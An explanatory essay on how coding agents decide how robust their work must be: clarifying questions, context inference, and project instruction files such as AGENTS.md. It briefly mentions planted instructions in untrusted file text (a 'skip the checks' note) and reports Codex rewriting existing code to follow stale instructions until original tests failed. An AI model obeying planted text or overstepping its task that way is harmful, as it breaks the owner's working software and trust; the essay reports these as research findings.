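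Offering answers also helps an owner who hadn't thought about the question, since reading "it will run by itself" may remind them that somebody will want this every night. If they choose that answer, the agent needs to ask right away who should get the email when the script stops. After any other answer, it can start work.

The same approach works outside software. Before an AI writes half a page on a supplier's contract to prepare someone for a phone call, it could ask whether anyone will rely on the page after the call. If it asked "Do you want this to be thorough?" instead, the person would again say yes automatically.

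### How systems choose their questions

In the table, a person wrote the question in advance. Researchers have mostly worked on the harder problem of getting a system to identify for itself what a particular request leaves unspecified.

*ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) is an early and influential system that checks whether a request is clear before delivering code. It assumes that the programs a model writes for the same request will behave alike if the request is clear and differently if it is vague. For example, "Write a function to sort a list" might produce some programs that sort upwards and others that sort downwards. ClarifyGPT first has the model invent test inputs, including awkward ones, and creates more by making small random changes, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. The model then writes several programs for the request, and ClarifyGPT runs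 them all on those inputs. If the outputs match, it treats the request as clear and delivers code. If they differ, the model compares the programs to find the ambiguity and asks the user about it.

With ten people answering ClarifyGPT's questions, GPT-4's success rate on a set of short Python exercises rose from 70.96% to 80.80%. The method's weakness is that the programs it compares give different results when one of them has a bug, as well as when the request is unclear. In later tests reported in *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), only about 17% of ClarifyGPT's questions matched one that the benchmark's designers considered necessary.

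CONTRA begins with questions instead of programs:

1. The model lists possible questions, with two plausible answers to each, and continues until two rounds in a row produce nothing new.
2. It drops questions that don't concern the program's required behaviour, and those that the request already answers. To drop one as already answered, it has to cite the relevant text.
3. For each remaining question, it writes three programs that assume the first answer and three that assume the second. It runs all six on at least seven shared inputs. The question survives only if the two groups give different outputs on some input, with at least two programs in each group agreeing on their group's output.
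4. It asks one surviving question at a time, rechecks the list after each reply, and stops when nothing useful remains or it has asked five.

Fang and colleagues tested CONTRA with four models on 419 underspecified programming tasks and 80 complete ones. On average, 45% of the questions CONTRA asked were necessary, and it asked 38% of the necessary questions. Its F1 score, which combines those two measures, was 41.2%, nearly 14 points above the best competing method, but the final programs improved only slightly.

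Running the programs evidently removes many unnecessary questions and a few necessary ones. When Fang and colleagues removed that step from CONTRA with GPT-5-mini, it found 39% of the necessary questions, up from 35%, but only 28% of its questions were necessary, down from 36%.

In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained a model to ask better questions by having it practise on simulated users. They worked with image generation, using very detailed photo descriptions as the complete specifications. For each photo, they split the description into separate details, hid up to 15 of them and rewrote the rest as a short request. The small model Qwen3-8B then questioned a simulated user that could see the full description but was instructed to reveal only what it was asked. Qwen then wrote its own description of the image,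 and another model checked how many hidden details it contained. The researchers ran 32 conversations per request and trained Qwen to act more as it had in the conversations that recovered more details than average.

Qwen recovered 27.7% of the hidden details before training and 78.2% after, with the same number of questions. When it couldn't ask questions, it recovered about 14% both before and after training, so it had learned to ask better questions and not just to guess better. In a study with 76 people who tried to recreate a target image, the trained version produced closer matches. Participants answered an average of 2.8 questions per image, down from 4.9, though each question was longer.

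Those participants could look at the target image whenever they liked, whereas the shop owner can't look ahead to year two. M R and colleagues also rewarded every recovered detail equally. That made little difference for photographs, where the models ranked in the same order when details were weighted by importance. In the shop, asking about date formats would earn the same reward as asking about three years of unattended running, although the second question could matter a hundred times more.

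### Scripts that agree tonight and differ in year two

Comparing outputs is a poor way to detect that a request leaves the lifespan unclear. The twenty-line script and the script built to last three years produce identical tables from last month's order files. The request therefore counts as clear under ClarifyGPT's test, and the agent doesn't ask how long the script must last.

ClarifyGPT tests its sampled programs on awkward inputs, and an order with no date might make one script crash while the other reports the problem. The model would then probably ask what to do with undated orders, and after the owner answered, the agent still wouldn't know whether the script will run once or for years. The samples may not even disagree, because they all come from one model reading one request. If that model habitually writes quick scripts, every sample will be quick, and their agreement will be little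 evidence of what the owner wants.

CONTRA avoids the second problem by writing programs for each possible answer, but its filters would probably discard a question about duration. The relevance check would probably remove "How long will you use this?" because it isn't about what the program should output. If the question survived, the shared inputs would have to be valid under both answers, a rule that tends to exclude the inputs that would distinguish the programs. For example, a three-year script must handle a file with a renamed column, but a script for tonight's three files never has to read one. CONTRA discards a question when it finds no difference, although Fang and colleagues acknowledge that failing to find one doesn't prove there is none.

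A related tool they built as a plugin for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, comes closer. After the agent finishes, a separate model reads the request and the code changes and lists decisions the user never made. In their demonstration, a developer asks for the Python library Requests to support Brotli, a way of compressing web data. The new code needs a newer version of another package than Requests officially requires. It works on the developer's machine, but Fang and colleagues imagine a user with an older version of that package complaining three weeks later that the feature in the manual isn't there. The plugin finds the mismatch by reading the code and flags it as work the agent put off. The demonstration's one executable test concerns a different decision.

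In a trial on 40 small tasks, the plugin listed 262 decisions, 116 of which came only from that separate review and not from the agent's own report. For the shop, such a list might include "column names fixed in the code" and "no check for empty files", which would give the owner something to react to. But the agent has already built the script by then, so this loses the main advantage of asking first.

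A method would catch the lifespan question beforehand only if it deliberately put the question on its list and built a version for each answer. It would also need tests that simulate the passing of time. For the merging script, these could rename a column, empty one file, run the merge twice in a night and upgrade the programming language. Some qualities, such as ease of change, don't show up in any output. To test ease of change, the method could give each version to a fresh agent with the request "add a fourth sales channel", then measure how much work the change took and check whether the old merge still ran correctly.

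Researchers could compare a version of a program built for tonight with one built for three years by using measures similar to those in existing benchmarks. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* reports that 11.4% of features that had worked earlier failed at a later check. *Asuka-Bench* (2026) scores the handling of edge cases and invalid input separately from ordinary functions. The weakest agent passed 42% of those robustness checks and the strongest 88%, a wider spread than on ordinary functions. *SWE-NFI* (2026) gives separate scores for documentation, error handling, coding style and limits on which libraries the code may use, while checking that the program still works.

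The robust script would score higher on such tests almost every time, because they count its survival but not the extra time its owner spends waiting and reading. A usable method would have to count both, along with the odds that the column ever changes. Training on simulated conversations would need the same correction. The hidden details would have to include how long the script must last and what depends on it, and the reward would have to depend on how well the finished script served that particular user, including the time wasted on unneeded safeguards.

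ClarifyGPT and CONTRA look for gaps that vary from one request to the next, such as which way to sort a list. An agent doesn't need these methods to notice that nobody has told it how long a script must last. Most requests leave out lifespan and stakes, so a product team can write the question once, test the wording on real customers, and leave the agent to decide only whether the job justifies interrupting someone.

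## The case for reading the context instead of asking

An agent can check the shop owner's files before interrupting with a question. A new employee given the same one-line request would probably start by opening the folder that holds the order files. If the folder is named "october-meeting" and contains three exports and a half-finished slide deck, the employee would write a short script. If it contains eleven other scripts and a schedule that runs them all at 3 a.m., the employee would assume the new script will run on that schedule too. In either case, asking "How long will you need this?" would mostly show the owner that the employee hadn't looked.

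Context inference means working out unstated wishes from the wording, files, deadlines and stated purpose of a task. It takes an agent seconds and none of the owner's time, so it makes sense to do it before asking anything, even if the resulting evidence is weak.

Files can also contain facts that the owner doesn't know. Suppose the owner calls the script throwaway, but the stock system imports whatever is in the output folder every night. An agent that searches the settings for that folder's name will find the import. In the earlier example, confident wrong answers reduced the value of a question from 18 minutes to 6, and an agent can check some of those answers against the files. Reading the files also helps the agent ask better questions. The owner can answer "Everything in this folder runs at 3 a.m. Should this script run then too?" with a yes or no.

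Engineers want agents to infer intent from context, at least some of the time. In *From Correctness to Collaboration*, Dong, Sampath and colleagues (2025) analysed 91 files of standing rules that engineers at one large technology company had written for a coding agent. The 15 behaviours they found included "Infer Intent from Context" and "Understand Project Context before Acting", but also "Seek Help and Clarification". Dong and colleagues argue that the right behaviour differs between production software and rapid prototyping, but they did not measure whether an agent can tell which kind of work it is doing.

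### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models to assume

OpenAI's *Model Spec* instructs the assistant to assume by default that users want what "an average, reasonable human being" would want, and to interpret requests using contextual cues, background knowledge and the user's history. If the intent is still unclear, the assistant should give "a robust answer or a safe guess", state its assumptions and ask where appropriate. "Robust" here presumably means that the answer holds up under several readings of the request, not that all code should be built to last for years.

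What an average, reasonable person would want is a good guide when nearly everyone wants the same thing, such as a merge that leaves the original order files alone. It helps much less with working out how long a script must last. If 30% of the people who type the same request need the script for years and 70% need it for tonight, the agent has no average wish to follow.

Anthropic's guidance in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists "background desiderata" among the things Claude should attend to. These are unstated standards that a response should meet, and that a user might not mention even when describing their final goals. Its example is that a user probably doesn't want Claude to switch to a different programming language.

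People can't list everything they take for granted, which is a strong argument for reading the context instead of asking. But the programming language is an easy case because Claude can see it in the file it is editing. A one-line request and three order files may not show how long a script must last. Askell and colleagues warn Claude against assuming too much about what the user "really" wants, and tell it to ask in cases of genuine ambiguity. They leave Claude to judge whether an unstated lifespan is such a case.

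OpenAI's instructions for Codex contain a more specific rule. Tech Dev Notes' *prompts/gpt_5_1_prompt.md*, a copy of the prompt for the earlier model GPT-5.1, encourages the model to be ambitious and creative when the user is starting something new, and to do exactly what the user asks, with "surgical precision", in an existing codebase. The model therefore adapts to whether code already exists, not to how long new code must last. A merge needed for only one evening is quite likely to start in an empty folder, where the rule encourages ambition even though the owner wants twenty lines. The prompt also warns against "gold-plating", which limits this problem.

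OpenAI suggests that developers add their own prompt for its current models. The sample prompt in *Using GPT-6.2* instructs the model to make "reasonable, reversible assumptions", state them and carry on. The model should stop to clarify only if the scope changes significantly, it is blocked, the user needs to make a decision, or the next step is destructive or irreversible. Assuming that a warehouse script will run "tonight only" looks reversible, but parcels shipped to the wrong people because of the script are hard to get back.

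The same guide describes a tool that lets the model ask a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. An agent with this tool could start reading and cleaning the order files while the owner decides whether the merge will run again, so it has less need to choose between looking and asking.

### What each signal shows

"Quick" can describe the kind of work the owner wants, how soon they want it, or how small they think the job is. It can also just be polite, as in "a quick favour". Only the first meaning has much to do with quality. From "just for me", the agent can infer who will run the script and see it crash, but not how long the script will be used or what will depend on it. The bike-ride log was also just for its owner, and it stayed in use for years. Someone working alone can also pay suppliers from a private spreadsheet.

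A deadline shows when people will start using the work but gives little indication of when they will stop. Someone who says "I need this by five" may have a demo at five and be able to throw the work away at six, or may have a shop that has stopped taking orders. A fix for the shop goes straight into a system that customers are using, and it may stay there for years. The same words can carry very different stakes, so the agent needs to look for other evidence, such as an error log or a mention of customers, before it treats urgency as permission to skip checks.

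A stated purpose is usually the best clue in the request to how long the work must last and who depends on it. If a user writes "So I can see October's totals before the meeting", the work is for an event that will be over tomorrow. If the user writes "So the warehouse knows what to ship", a mistake would affect people outside the conversation. But people state the first use they have in mind, and someone who likes October's table may want one for November.

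Software projects offer further evidence in the repository, the store of a project's files and the history of changes to them.

| Signal in the repository | What it suggests | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Somebody expected to change the code and wanted to catch mistakes | A project template or an earlier agent may have added them unasked |
| Automated checks, which run the tests after each change | Several changes, and a wish to keep the code working | They usually go with tests, so they add little new information |
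| Deployment settings, which control where and when software runs | The code runs for real, perhaps with nobody watching | The service may have shut down last year |
| Release tags, which label published versions | Other people may depend on the code | The new script may not be part of any release |
| Many contributors | Somebody other than the author will read the code | A vital script can have a single author |
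| A scratch folder | The author meant to discard what is in it | Files stay there, and scheduled jobs can still call them |
| A branch (a separate line of changes) named "spike" or "hotfix" | An experiment, or a repair to a live system | People merge experiments and forget to rename them |

Deployment settings are probably the most useful of these clues because they help show both how long the code must last and what depends on it, and an agent can often check them. It can see whether a schedule still points to the folder and when the job last ran. Tests are weaker evidence than they used to be. When people wrote them by hand, tests showed that somebody thought the code was worth an afternoon's work. Now an agent can write fifty in a minute, and the owner may never read them.

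The absence of tests is even easier to misread. A repository may have none because nobody cares about the code, or because the person who depends on it has never heard of tests. Under the prompt that Tech Dev Notes reproduces, the model adds no tests to codebases that have none. That rule is sensible for a weekend project, but it also leaves a script untested when the shop's parcels depend on it. The sample prompt for GPT-6.2 is a little better, because the model adds tests if the user requests them, the repository requires them, or they would catch a specific regression (a fault in something that used to work) that existing tests would miss. The last exception could protect the shop if the model thinks of the fault.

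Diffchecker's *Old prompt (left), new prompt (right)*, a paste of what looks like a newer Codex prompt, has a rule closer to what the shop needs. Under this rule, test coverage should "scale with risk and blast radius" (how much else a mistake could damage). An agent following it would look at what reads the merged file instead of counting existing tests. The paste is anonymous, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI uses.

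The problem with code style is different. It shows the owner's past habits, which may not match what the owner wants now. If the owner's other scripts all use long, clear variable names, the new one should too, since matching them takes no extra time. But the other eleven scripts having test suites doesn't mean the owner wants one tonight, because those scripts run every night and this one may not.

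Other kinds of work leave similar clues. An AI drafting a page on a supplier's contract might see a calendar entry for a call at three, or a folder named "contract register" where colleagues look up terms. A spreadsheet that six other workbooks link to is clearly no longer one person's rough calculation. These clues can mislead in the same ways.

### Adding the signals up

Since no single clue settles the matter, the agent has to combine them, and Bayes' rule gives the method. It is easiest in odds, meaning the chance that the script must last divided by the chance that it needn't. Each signal multiplies the odds by a ratio:

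odds after = odds before × (how common the signal is when work must last ÷ how common it is when work is throwaway)

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose 30% of such scripts must last, which gives odds of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. The request contains the word "quick", which appears in 20% of requests for lasting work and 40% of requests for throwaway work. That halves the odds to 0.21, a probability of about 18%. The repository has tests and automated checks, a combination found with 60% of lasting scripts and 15% of throwaway ones. That multiplies the odds by four, to 0.86, a probability of about 46%.

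Now suppose the agent treats the tests and the automated checks as separate evidence and multiplies the odds by four for each. The odds rise to 3.4 and the probability to about 77%, although the agent has seen the same files. The checks mostly exist to run the tests, so a repository with tests will usually have checks too. The ratio for the checks should therefore compare how common they are for lasting and throwaway scripts, counting only repositories with tests. If 90% of those repositories have checks in both cases, the ratio is one and the probability stays at 46%. If 90% have them for lasting scripts and 75% for throwaway ones, the ratio is 1.2 and the probability is about 51%.

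In *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) guard against the same error when they infer a project's habits from its code. In one library, the functions that find the smallest and largest item in a list treat an empty list the same way. Both rely on the same helper function, so the researchers don't count them as independent evidence of a habit.

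With the earlier figures (240 minutes lost by under-building, 20 by over-building), the agent builds the robust script at both 46% and 77%. The error does affect whether the agent asks first. A reliable answer is worth about 11 minutes at 46%, which justifies a five-minute question, but at 77% it seems to be worth only 4.5 minutes, so the agent wrongly skips the question.

Double counting does more damage when the clues suggest that the script won't need to last. Suppose the request says "quick" and "just for me", the files sit in a scratch folder, and the agent halves the odds that the script must last for each of these three clues. It ends up with a 5% chance and writes the quick script. But if all three clues come from one fact, that the owner thinks of this as a small job, the agent should halve the odds only once. The chance is then 18%, at which the quick script loses 42 minutes on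 average and the robust one loses 16.

Context can also make a question more useful. At the starting chance of 30%, an answer is worth 14 minutes, so the agent shouldn't ask if reaching the owner takes 15. The word "quick" alone lowers the chance to 18% and raises the value of an answer to 16 minutes, which just about justifies asking. The agent needs much stronger evidence to settle the matter without asking. For example, a schedule that already runs every script in the folder might multiply the original odds by 50 and raise the chance to 96%, at which point even a two-minute question isn't worth asking.

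### Evidence that agents can infer such things

Nobody appears to have measured these ratios, but researchers have tested how well agents pick up other things that users leave unsaid. In one study, He and colleagues looked at norms, meaning a project's own requirements and conventions. One task had a model extend a feature of Jinja, a Python library for filling in templates. The model added tests and documentation, and its code passed all 171 functional checks, but it left out the changelog entry that Jinja's contribution guide requires. An agent can therefore miss a requirement even when the project has written it down.

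The researchers built RepoNorm, a system that looks for such norms before any task begins. It collects written rules from guides and settings, infers unwritten ones from the code, and searches for counterexamples. In tests on 121 tasks with three models, compliance with norms that the task description left out rose by 11–18% relative to the same models without the extra guidance. In a sample of the norms RepoNorm produced, 86% were correct.

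RepoNorm records where each norm applies, under what condition and with what exceptions. The same details would also help an AI judge how long its work must last. It would be risky to conclude from the shop's eleven scripts that "scripts here have tests." The narrower norm "scripts in the nightly folder have tests, if they run on the schedule" fits the same evidence and doesn't cover a merge for one meeting.

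The user's history can also provide clues. *ToM-SWE* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) pairs a coding agent with a second agent that keeps a profile of the user, summarising after each session what they wanted and how they like to work. The coding agent can consult the second agent on later tasks. The researchers tested this on 500 real software problems with deliberately vague descriptions, using simulated users based on 15 developer profiles. With Claude Sonnet 4, the pair solved 59.7% of the problems, compared with 18.1% for an ordinary agent. Simply letting the coding agent search old sessions worked less well, and with the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet it reduced the share solved from 18.7% to 14.4%.

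Much of the gain may have come from learning how to question each user, so it does not prove that history can replace questions. The profiles recorded the developers' habits but not the missing details of each problem, which the simulated user could supply when asked. Some of these users answered only the first of several questions, or ignored any that came after work had begun. The main score also measured whether the code passed the original tests, not whether the amount of testing and documentation suited the person.

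Over three weeks, 17 real developers accepted 74% of 174 suggestions outright and another 12% with changes, though the study had no comparison group. One typical suggestion was to add a test for a new function. The success rate fell sharply when the request was extremely vague, which is also when an agent most needs the help. A profile that records "write tests first" describes the developer's general practice, so it points towards over-building when that developer wants a script that only has to last one evening.

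No published experiment seems to have tested whether a model can infer a task's lifespan or stakes from a repository or past sessions, but a method for testing this exists. For *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, an auditor read only what an agent could have known before each of 147 groups of later requirements, wrote down up to three likely next requests, and compared them with the real one. Researchers could similarly show a model a repository as it stood when someone added a script, ask for the chance that the script would still be in use two years later, and check the answer against what happened. They would have to look beyond the repository's history, because a script can go unchanged for two years while a scheduler runs it every night, and a merge that the owner keeps on a laptop may never enter a repository.

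## The case for stating expectations once, in project instruction files

The eleven scripts in the shop's nightly folder all run at 3 a.m. with nobody watching, and the warehouse ships parcels based on their output. They probably all need to last about as long, and a failure in any of them would probably be about as serious. If the owner asks for a twelfth script, it will very likely have the same requirements. If the owner writes these down once, in a file the agent reads at the start of every session, the owner doesn't have to repeat them and the agent doesn't have to guess.

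Suppose the owner gives the agent 40 jobs in that project over a year. With the earlier figures and a 10% chance that each script must last, guessing loses an average of 18 minutes a job, or 12 hours in total. Asking a two-minute question each time takes 80 minutes. If the file takes 10 minutes to write, it saves time compared with asking from the sixth job onward, or from the first if the owner is hard to reach and each question takes 15 minutes.

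The file also helps when the person typing a request doesn't know what depends on the result. Somebody at the phone desk could ask for a change to the merge without realising that the warehouse uses it, but the agent would still have the owner's line about the warehouse. The file is useful at night too, when an agent running on a schedule has nobody to ask.

All this assumes that expectations rarely change between tasks in one project, which nobody seems to have measured. If four of the 40 jobs are throwaway and the file describes only the nightly scripts, the agent over-builds four times. That wastes 80 minutes, and writing the file takes another 10, so the total is slightly worse than asking every time. An exception for a scratch folder that covered three of the four jobs would cut the total to 30 minutes.

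### How the files reach the agent

AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md are plain text files that people keep in a project's folders. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, Claude Code reads every CLAUDE.md in the folder where the user launched it and in the parent folders above. It also reads a company-wide file, if an administrator has installed one, and a personal file that covers all of the user's projects. It joins these into one text, with the broadest instructions first and those closest to the launch folder last.

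A CLAUDE.md file in a subfolder loads only when Claude reads something in that subfolder. A rule that users limit to certain files loads when Claude reads a matching one. If the owner puts "keep it short" in a CLAUDE.md inside an otherwise empty scratch folder, an agent that goes straight to writing a new script there may never load it, so an exception for throwaway work is safer in the main file.

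Other tools load instruction files differently. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, Gemini CLI merges files from three levels. Hermes uses the first type of file it finds, and blocks the whole file if a scan detects what looks like an attack. Claude Code used to ignore AGENTS.md, but since September 2026 it has read that file when there is no CLAUDE.md, according to *Claude Code Memory*, a page on a personal website. Developers can set up helper agents that skip CLAUDE.md, so a helper might write part of the nightly script without information about the warehouse.

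When instructions in AGENTS.md files conflict, the file nearest to the code the agent is editing takes precedence, and anything the user types in the conversation overrides every file. These rules are only guidance, and each tool implements its own version.

Claude Code and Codex both insert the project instruction file into the conversation as a user message, as Xu and Wu (2026) explain in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec*, when two messages of the same rank conflict, the later one wins. If the owner types "this one is just for tonight", the agent should therefore write a quick twenty-line script, even though the file describes years of nightly runs. If the request doesn't mention lifespan, the agent should follow the file. If neither the request nor the file mentions it, the agent has to guess.

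An agent opens many files as it works, and it shouldn't follow instructions in most of them. The *Model Spec* gives tool outputs, including the text of files the agent opens with a tool, no authority by default. They gain authority only if a higher-ranked instruction delegates it. An AGENTS.md file in the working directory deserves more trust than a random file because the user chose to work in that directory, and whoever maintains the project put the file there to instruct agents. By contrast, a stranger could have typed "skip the checks" into the notes field of a marketplace order. Caution is also warranted when a user downloads somebody else's project, because its AGENTS.md comes with it.

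Even a trusted file does not guarantee that the agent will follow it. Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md as context and "not enforced configuration", and recommends using separate settings to block an action regardless of what Claude decides. The owner can use the file to explain that a wrong address sends a parcel to a stranger, but should use a permission setting to stop the agent from changing live orders.

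### What people put in them

Most software projects have no instruction file for AI agents. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a census that found agent instructions in 26.3% of 22,854 popular GitHub repositories.

*Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of what the files contain. It covers 2,303 files from 1,925 repositories, but its figures on content come from a random sample of 332 files that the researchers sorted by hand into 16 categories. Half of those categories have some bearing on lifespan or stakes.

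| Category | Share of files | What an agent could learn about lifespan or stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | 75.9% | How to run the tests, but rarely how much testing a new script deserves |
| Implementation details | 70.8% | The preferred coding style |
| System overview | 59.0% | Perhaps what the software is for and who uses it |
| Maintenance | 44.6% | That the code must stay easy to change |
| Deployment and operations | 18.4% | That the code runs for real |
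| Security | 14.8% | Some of what could go wrong |
| Performance | 14.5% | Very little |
| Project management | 5.4% | Perhaps a timeline or the current phase |

None of the 16 categories is for lifespan, maturity or prototype status. A line such as "this is a prototype" would probably count as system overview, along with lists of features. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025), a study of rule files for the code editor Cursor, has no broad category for lifespan either. Its five are project, convention, guideline, instructions for the language model, and example. In *Methodological Harness in Agentic Software Engineering* (2026), the closest category to stakes is "graduated autonomy", which presumably covers how far an agent may act alone. It appears in 13–27% of rule files, depending on the group of repositories.

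There is no good estimate of how often developers write down how long their code must last, but the low figures for security and performance suggest that it is uncommon. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues point out that developers may handle security in other ways, such as code reviews and automatic scanners. But scanners don't check whether anyone has stated how long the code must last.

### A file for the shop

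The owner could cover the whole project in a few lines:

```
# What this project is for

Lifespan: everything in nightly/ runs unattended at 3 a.m. and must
keep working until at least the end of 2029.

Users: the warehouse ships parcels from merged.csv, and the accountant
reads it. Neither of them reads code.

A late file delays parcels by a day, and a wrong address sends a customer's parcel to a stranger. If in doubt, stop and email me.

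Exception: scripts in scratch/ are for one use. Keep them short, with no
tests or manual, but ask me before changing live orders.

Last checked: 5 December 2026. Check these lines with me after 1 June
2027, or sooner if a scheduled job starts using anything in scratch/.
```

Like a good question, the file states facts the owner knows and doesn't use the term "production quality". Under the exception, a one-off script doesn't need tests or a manual, but the agent still has to ask before the script changes live orders.

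Anthropic recommends instructions "concrete enough to verify", such as naming the test command instead of asking the agent to test its changes. "Until at least the end of 2029" is a clear fact, but the agent still has to work out that columns may be renamed before then. A developer could add a rule to stop the merge whenever an expected column is missing. The shop owner probably wouldn't think of that, so how much the file helps this owner depends on how well the agent can turn facts into safeguards.

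The same kind of note would work for documents. In a folder of supplier contracts, it could explain that colleagues use the summaries as a record of what the firms agreed, except for those in one subfolder, which are notes for phone calls.

### Whether the files change the work

Three experiments have compared agents with and without such files. Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, had Codex recreate 124 small code changes from 10 repositories, once with the project's AGENTS.md and once without. With the file, median running time fell from 99 to 70 seconds, and median output tokens fell by 17%. They reviewed 50 results to check that the agent had made a real attempt, but didn't measure whether the code was correct.

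Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) measured correctness in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*. They ran four combinations of agent and model on 138 tasks from 12 repositories whose developers had written an instruction file, and on 300 tasks from an older benchmark whose projects had none. The agents tried every task without a file and with a model-generated one, and they also tried the 138 newer tasks with the developers' file.

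The developers' files raised the share of solved tasks by 2.4% on average, which could easily be chance. The generated files lowered it by 0.5% on the older tasks and 2% on the newer ones, which could also be chance, and raised costs by 20–23%. But the agents followed the instructions. They ran more tests and searched and read more files. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used uv 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when the file didn't mention it.

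*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) compared three setups in 288 runs of Claude Code and Codex. The agent had no file, the whole AGENTS.md in its context throughout, or a set of project notes where it could look things up. The table shows how often the code passed hidden tests in each setup.

| Delivery | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| No file | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| Whole file, always present | 55.6% | 56.9% |
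| Notes to consult when needed | 55.6% | 52.9% |

The differences are small, but the study had only 15 tasks for Claude Code and 17 for Codex. Khatri calculated that it would detect a true difference of 30 percentage points only 57% of the time. In four near misses that Khatri examined, the agents failed because they designed or wired up the code wrongly, not because they lacked a fact that the file could have supplied.

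Another of Khatri's results is more useful for choosing between quick and robust work. The instruction file for one project, opshin, contains a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite 3.67 times per run without the file, 2.44 times with the file always present, and 1.67 times when it could consult the notes. It finished nearly a quarter faster in each of the last two cases. The file seems to have changed how the agent tested its work, though the overall success rate barely changed. This is a tentative finding from five tasks, and Codex showed no such change in speed.

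So these null results on passing tests are weak evidence on whether an agent can learn from a file how robust its work should be. The shop's quick and robust scripts would both pass such tests tonight. The experiments also used code that developers had merged into maintained projects, so no task called for throwaway work. And if the studied files resemble those in *Agent READMEs*, few of them included a lifespan. Gloaguen and colleagues leave the code's security and efficiency to future work.

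There is better evidence that agents follow concrete rules. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues looked at two projects before and after their developers added a rule about indenting code by four spaces. The share of agent-written lines that broke the rule fell from 61% to 11% in one project and from 20% to 8% in the other. Two projects are too few to prove that the rule caused the change, and indentation is far easier to get right than judging what a script needs to keep working for three years.

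Researchers could test this directly by giving an agent the same request in two copies of one project. One copy would contain the line about running until 2029, and the other would contain a line describing everything as single-use. They could then rename a column in both, compare what broke, and count how much extra code the owner had to read.

### When the file is out of date

Suppose the owner began the order project as a trial and wrote "This is a prototype. Don't write tests." The trial went well, and six months later the warehouse started shipping from the merged file. If nobody edits those instructions, the agent reads them at the start of every session and keeps building quick scripts. One under-built script loses 240 minutes, three times the total for asking a question before each of the 40 jobs.

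Old lines tend to stay in these files. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found that developers had changed 59–67% of files more than once, depending on the tool, but mostly to add text. In a sample of 100 later edits, 66 added instructions and only 19 deleted any. The problem may be worse in company projects, since Xu and Wu cite a study of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of such files never changed after their first version.

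Agents also usually follow outdated lines in instruction files. Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file prescribed one convention and the existing code used another, such as printing messages instead of logging them. Claude Code and Codex then added a feature to each project. About 90% of their choices matched the outdated file and 4% matched the code. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those.

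Xu and Wu attribute this to training. Models learn to rank tool output below instructions to protect against malicious text, and the file reaches the model as an instruction while the code arrives as tool output. They largely fixed the problem by adding a sentence to the user's personal instruction file giving existing code precedence over documentation. After that, 91% of choices matched the code.

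This fix could do harm when the outdated instruction is a prototype label. The existing code in the order project is prototype code, with no checks and hard-coded file names, so an agent that follows it will write more of the same. In Xu and Wu's projects the code was right and the file was wrong. Here both are out of date, and the only sign of that is the warehouse's reliance on the output.

An outdated lifespan also produces no error message, because every command still works when the label "prototype" is wrong. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026), Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues studied real instructions that had become wrong, including a test command for a folder that had since moved. Agents used that command in 78 of 80 runs. They usually needed a few extra steps to recover, and they fixed the bug in nearly every run, but none of them corrected the instruction file, even though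 the missing folder gave them something to notice.

Automatic checks for stale documentation would probably miss the label too. *Codified Context* (2026), a report on one complex project, describes a program that warns the agent when source files change but the matching documentation doesn't. The shop's code might not change on the day the warehouse starts using it, so such a program might give no warning. A better check would look for new dependence on the code, such as a scheduled job that runs a script from the scratch folder. The last entry in the sample file is an instruction for the agent to watch for this, and the review date covers changes that leave no trace in the project.

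### Rules for the project that don't fit the job

The opposite mistake occurs when an agent applies production rules to an experiment. One commit quoted in *Agent READMEs* added "Write tests for every change" under the heading "CRITICAL". That rule is sensible for the nightly merge, but an agent that followed it for tonight's sales totals would over-build. The owner could override the rule in the request but would have to remember to do so each time, and the file was supposed to save that kind of effort.

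A personal file applies to all of a user's projects, so its rules are more likely to reach work they don't suit. Somebody who writes "always add tests" there after a bad experience with one system will also get tests for every small experiment. Adding the opposite rule to a project file may not fix this, because Anthropic says Claude "may pick one arbitrarily" when two rules contradict each other. Preferences such as variable names suit a personal file, but lifespan and stakes belong in a file for the project or for a single folder in it.

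Files that the agent writes itself can also turn its guesses into instructions. Claude Code's `/init` command examines a project and drafts a CLAUDE.md with the build commands, test instructions and conventions it finds. If the draft includes "this is a production system", the agent may have inferred that from tests and settings it would have seen anyway. Writing the guess down adds no evidence, but in the next session the agent reads it as an instruction and will probably give it more weight than it deserves.

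Claude Code's automatic memory carries a similar risk. Claude saves notes about the preferences it discovers and loads them in later sessions of the same project. If the owner asks for no tests on a one-evening merge and Claude records "owner prefers no tests", it could also skip tests for the nightly scripts next month. The note would need to record that the request was about throwaway work.

In the experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues, agents solved significantly more tasks with instruction files written by developers than with generated ones. That result is again about passing tests, but it makes sense for lifespan too, since people can write down plans that no file in the project contains. Anthropic offers an optional version of `/init` that asks follow-up questions and shows the user a proposal before it writes anything. This would be a good time to ask how long the project must last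 and who depends on it. The user would answer once per project, and the AI would not have to guess.

### Work outside any project

The shop owner's first request may not belong to a project. The owner might drag three order files into a chat window, or open a coding agent in an empty folder. In either case the agent has no instruction file to load, and a person who has never heard of AGENTS.md won't write one before asking for the orders to be merged. Instruction files help developers most, and developers already know that the lifespan of code matters.

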